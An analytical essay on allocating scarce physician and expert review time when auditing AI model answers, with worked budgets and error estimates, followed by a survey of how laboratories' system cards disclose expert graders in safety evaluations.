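An hour of expert time also does much more good in some uses than in others. A second radiologist's reading helps one woman, whereas a HealthBench criterion or a clearer instruction to Meta's reviewers can be used repeatedly without more expert time.

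### 10,000 answers and 400 hours

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 answers to specialist medical questions and 400 hours of physicians' time, which would cost $38,000 at Mercor's average rate. At 15 minutes each, the physicians can rate 1,600 answers. Several generalists have already rated all 10,000:

| Generalists' verdict | Answers | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 0 |
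| Split | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Unanimously passed | 8,400 | 300 | 8,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The laboratory withholds the flagged answers and passes the rest unless a physician objects. Without physicians, it would miss 400 errors. We assume for now that the physicians are always right and compare three plans. Under the random plan, physicians review 1,600 answers chosen at random from the whole batch. Under the suspicion plan, they review every split or flagged answer. Under the mixed plan, they review every split answer and 600 randomly chosen unanimous passes.

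| | Random plan | Suspicion plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers rated | 96 | 600 | 0 |
| Split answers rated | 160 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unanimous passes rated | 1,344 | 0 | 600 |
| Missed errors found | 64 | 100 | 121 |
| Errors still missed | 336 | 300 | 279 |
| Margin on the 300 unanimously passed faults | about 85 | no estimate | about 125 |

The margins are 95 per cent margins, so the mixed plan would typically put the hidden faults somewhere between 175 and 425.

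The suspicion plan uses 150 hours to confirm flags that were already right on 600 answers, where the expert gain is zero. It also leaves the laboratory with no idea whether the unanimous passes contain 300 faults or 3,000.

The mixed plan finds the most faults, nearly all of them among the split answers. One in ten split answers is faulty, compared with one in 28 unanimous passes, so finding a fault costs about $240 among the split answers and $665 among the passes. Like the smear laboratories' recheck, checking 600 random passes is more useful for measuring how common faults are than for correcting them. Finding all 300 faults among the passes would take 2,100 hours, but a laboratory that knows they exist can decide to delay a release or look for a better signal.

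A laboratory that wants only the model's overall score should choose the random plan, which estimates the 10 per cent fault rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The margin shrinks to about 1 point if the laboratory also uses the generalists' verdicts, much as Google DeepMind's method does.

In practice, nobody would know these proportions at the start. The physicians could first rate 100 random answers from each of the three groups, which takes 75 hours. If all 100 flags proved right, the share of false flags would very probably be below 3 per cent, and the physicians could skip the other 500. The split answers and passes from this pilot count towards the mixed plan, but the 100 flagged answers do not. By rating those instead of 100 more passes, the physicians would miss three or four more errors.

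### When one topic does most of the harm

The mixed plan treats every fault as equally bad. Suppose that 600 of the unanimously passed answers concern drug doses, and that a fault in one of these does 20 units of harm, while any other fault does 1. Dose answers are faulty at the same rate as the rest, so the 600 contain about 21 faults.

Reading all 600 finds about as many faults as reading a random 600, but prevents roughly 430 units of harm instead of 50. Having a physician read a dose answer that every generalist passed now prevents about seven times as much harm as having them read an ordinary split answer. The best plan is to read every dose answer first, however the generalists rated it, and then the split answers.

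Together, these would use all 1,600 ratings and leave none for the other 7,800 unanimous passes. Skipping 200 ordinary split answers would miss about 20 minor faults but free experts to check a random sample of 200 passes. The sample would give only a crude estimate of the faults among the 7,800, with a margin of about 200 either way, but it could reveal another topic with serious problems.

### When experts agree only 70 per cent of the time

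The assumption that physicians are always right matters far more. Suppose two physicians agree on 70 per cent of answers, close to the 71 per cent agreement among GDPval's professionals. If they err independently and equally often on faulty and sound answers, each is wrong about 18 per cent of the time.

In the mixed plan, the physicians would then catch 17 or 18 of the 21 faults among the 600 random passes, but they would also reject about 106 sound answers. The laboratory would multiply the 124 rejections by 14 and conclude that the unanimous passes contained about 1,730 faults, when the true number is 300. The random plan would put the overall fault rate at 25 per cent instead of 10. Even a laboratory that knew the physicians' exact error rate and corrected for it would have a margin of error of about 430 faults either way, which is more than the true number.

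When faults are rare and experts are this unreliable, single readings can't measure how common the faults are. The laboratory would do better to drop the random passes and get more opinions on the split answers. On a first reading, physicians would reject 247 of the 1,000 split answers, and only 82 of those would be faulty. A second opinion on each rejection, and a third where the first two differed, would take about 400 more ratings. This would cut wrong rejections from 165 to 55, while faults caught would fall only from 82 to 79.

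That leaves about 50 hours. The physicians could probably use them best by working out why they disagree (the questions may omit details about the patient, for instance) and writing clearer instructions together. Once the physicians agree more often, it would be worth taking a random sample again.

### When experts can write a reusable marking scheme

Suppose the physicians are reliable again, and that many of the hidden faults follow patterns they can describe. They spend 100 hours writing a marking scheme, and a model judge applies it to the 8,400 unanimous passes. It rejects 500, of which 150 are faulty. Reading those 500 takes the physicians another 125 hours, which leaves time to read 600 split answers and 100 randomly chosen passes that the judge also accepted.

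This plan finds about 212 missed errors instead of 121. On the next batch of the same kind, the physicians can reuse the scheme, so they have time to read all 1,000 split answers and find about 252 missed errors. The scheme doesn't need to be very good to be worth writing. If only 60 of the 500 rejected answers were faulty, the plan would still roughly match the mixed plan on the first batch.

The scheme's weak point is its small random sample. If the physicians read 100 randomly chosen answers, they have about a 15 per cent chance of finding none of the 150 faults that the scheme overlooked. If the next model makes different mistakes, the laboratory may not notice for some time. The laboratory should probably have the physicians read fewer split answers and more randomly chosen ones.

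Marking schemes also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which a higher score would mean little. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on it, only 1.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newer HealthBench Professional, it scored 64.7 and led by 4.2 points. (OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on 22 September 2026 after finding a misconfigured test, which probably explains why Vellum reported 63.4.) A laboratory that relies on a marking scheme therefore has to set aside expert hours for the next one.

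### What laboratories disclose about their experts

To repeat this calculation for a real model, an outsider would need to know how many experts judged its outputs, in which fields and for how long. System cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with new models, contain only part of this. The table covers some of the biological and chemical tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra:

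| Expert work | People | Field | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: rating the model's help with chemical threats | 3 | Chemistry | Not given |
| Anthropic: planning exercise, biologists taking part | 5 | Plant pathology or microbiology | 16 |
| Anthropic: planning exercise, graders | Not given | "independent domain experts" | Not given |
| OpenAI: virology baseline | 36 | Virology | Not given |
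| OpenAI: baseline on published laboratory protocols | 19 | Scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience | Not given |
| OpenAI: baseline on unpublished protocols | 12 | Experts with doctorates | Not given |
| OpenAI: survey to help set danger thresholds | 14 | "external experts" | Not given |

Most of the experts in OpenAI's rows took the tests themselves to provide a baseline, or gave an opinion on where a threshold should be, rather than rating outputs. This can be an efficient use of their time, because test scores can be reused. Both companies still compare their models with the same group of virologists. Anthropic uses the group's average score, 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI uses roughly its 80th percentile score, 31 per cent. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored far above both figures.

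Such thresholds are fragile when they are based on small groups. OpenAI set the threshold for the unpublished protocols at the 80th percentile of 12 people's scores, roughly the third-best score. For another test, with 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the company reports the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent but not how many experts contributed to it.

The three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 show how much can depend on one person. Two rated its help 3 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average determines whether the model ranks as a specialist or only as a time-saver. Anthropic reports the disagreement but doesn't explain it or say how long each chemist worked with the model.

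In Anthropic's planning exercise, five biologists each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the general microbiologists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. But specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. In related tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. With only five teams, the scores can't show how much the specialists' knowledge helped.

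The same graders rated every team, but Anthropic doesn't report how many there were or how they settled disagreements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if a developer reports the number of independent graders per item and how their disagreements were resolved. At a minimum, the developer must describe the grading instructions and state whether grading was blind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a broader proposal, also covers how developers recruited and paid human judges, how consistently the judges rated, and whom they failed to represent.

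A paper can report these details briefly. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of software that evaluates research ideas, lists its experts' ratings by discipline and their years of experience. The experts earned $25 per idea, plus $10 for written comments. The researchers also checked the blinding by asking experts to guess which system they were rating, and the guesses were no better than chance.

Later disclosures are more detailed in some respects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November card, which describes two planning scenarios, each with 16 participants and a limit of 16 hours per person. If every participant used the full time, the scenarios took 512 hours in total, more than the whole budget in the example. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The weight this rise deserves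 depends on how many graders made the estimate and how much their estimates differed.

Outside evaluators also rely on the developer's own experts. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one programming task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

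Developers disclose least about ordinary rating work. Anthropic's section on crowd workers describes their tasks, which are comparing answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the company's standards for their treatment. It doesn't give the number of workers, their fields or their hours, or a rule for passing an item to an expert. OpenAI's health section reports scores from physicians' marking schemes but no new check of how well the judge agrees with physicians.

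OpenAI's test of factual errors uses conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, so user flags serve as a built-in routing rule. The company warns that these cases are unusually difficult and that error rates in normal use should be much lower. The test can't measure how often the model makes mistakes that users don't notice, which would require an audit sample.
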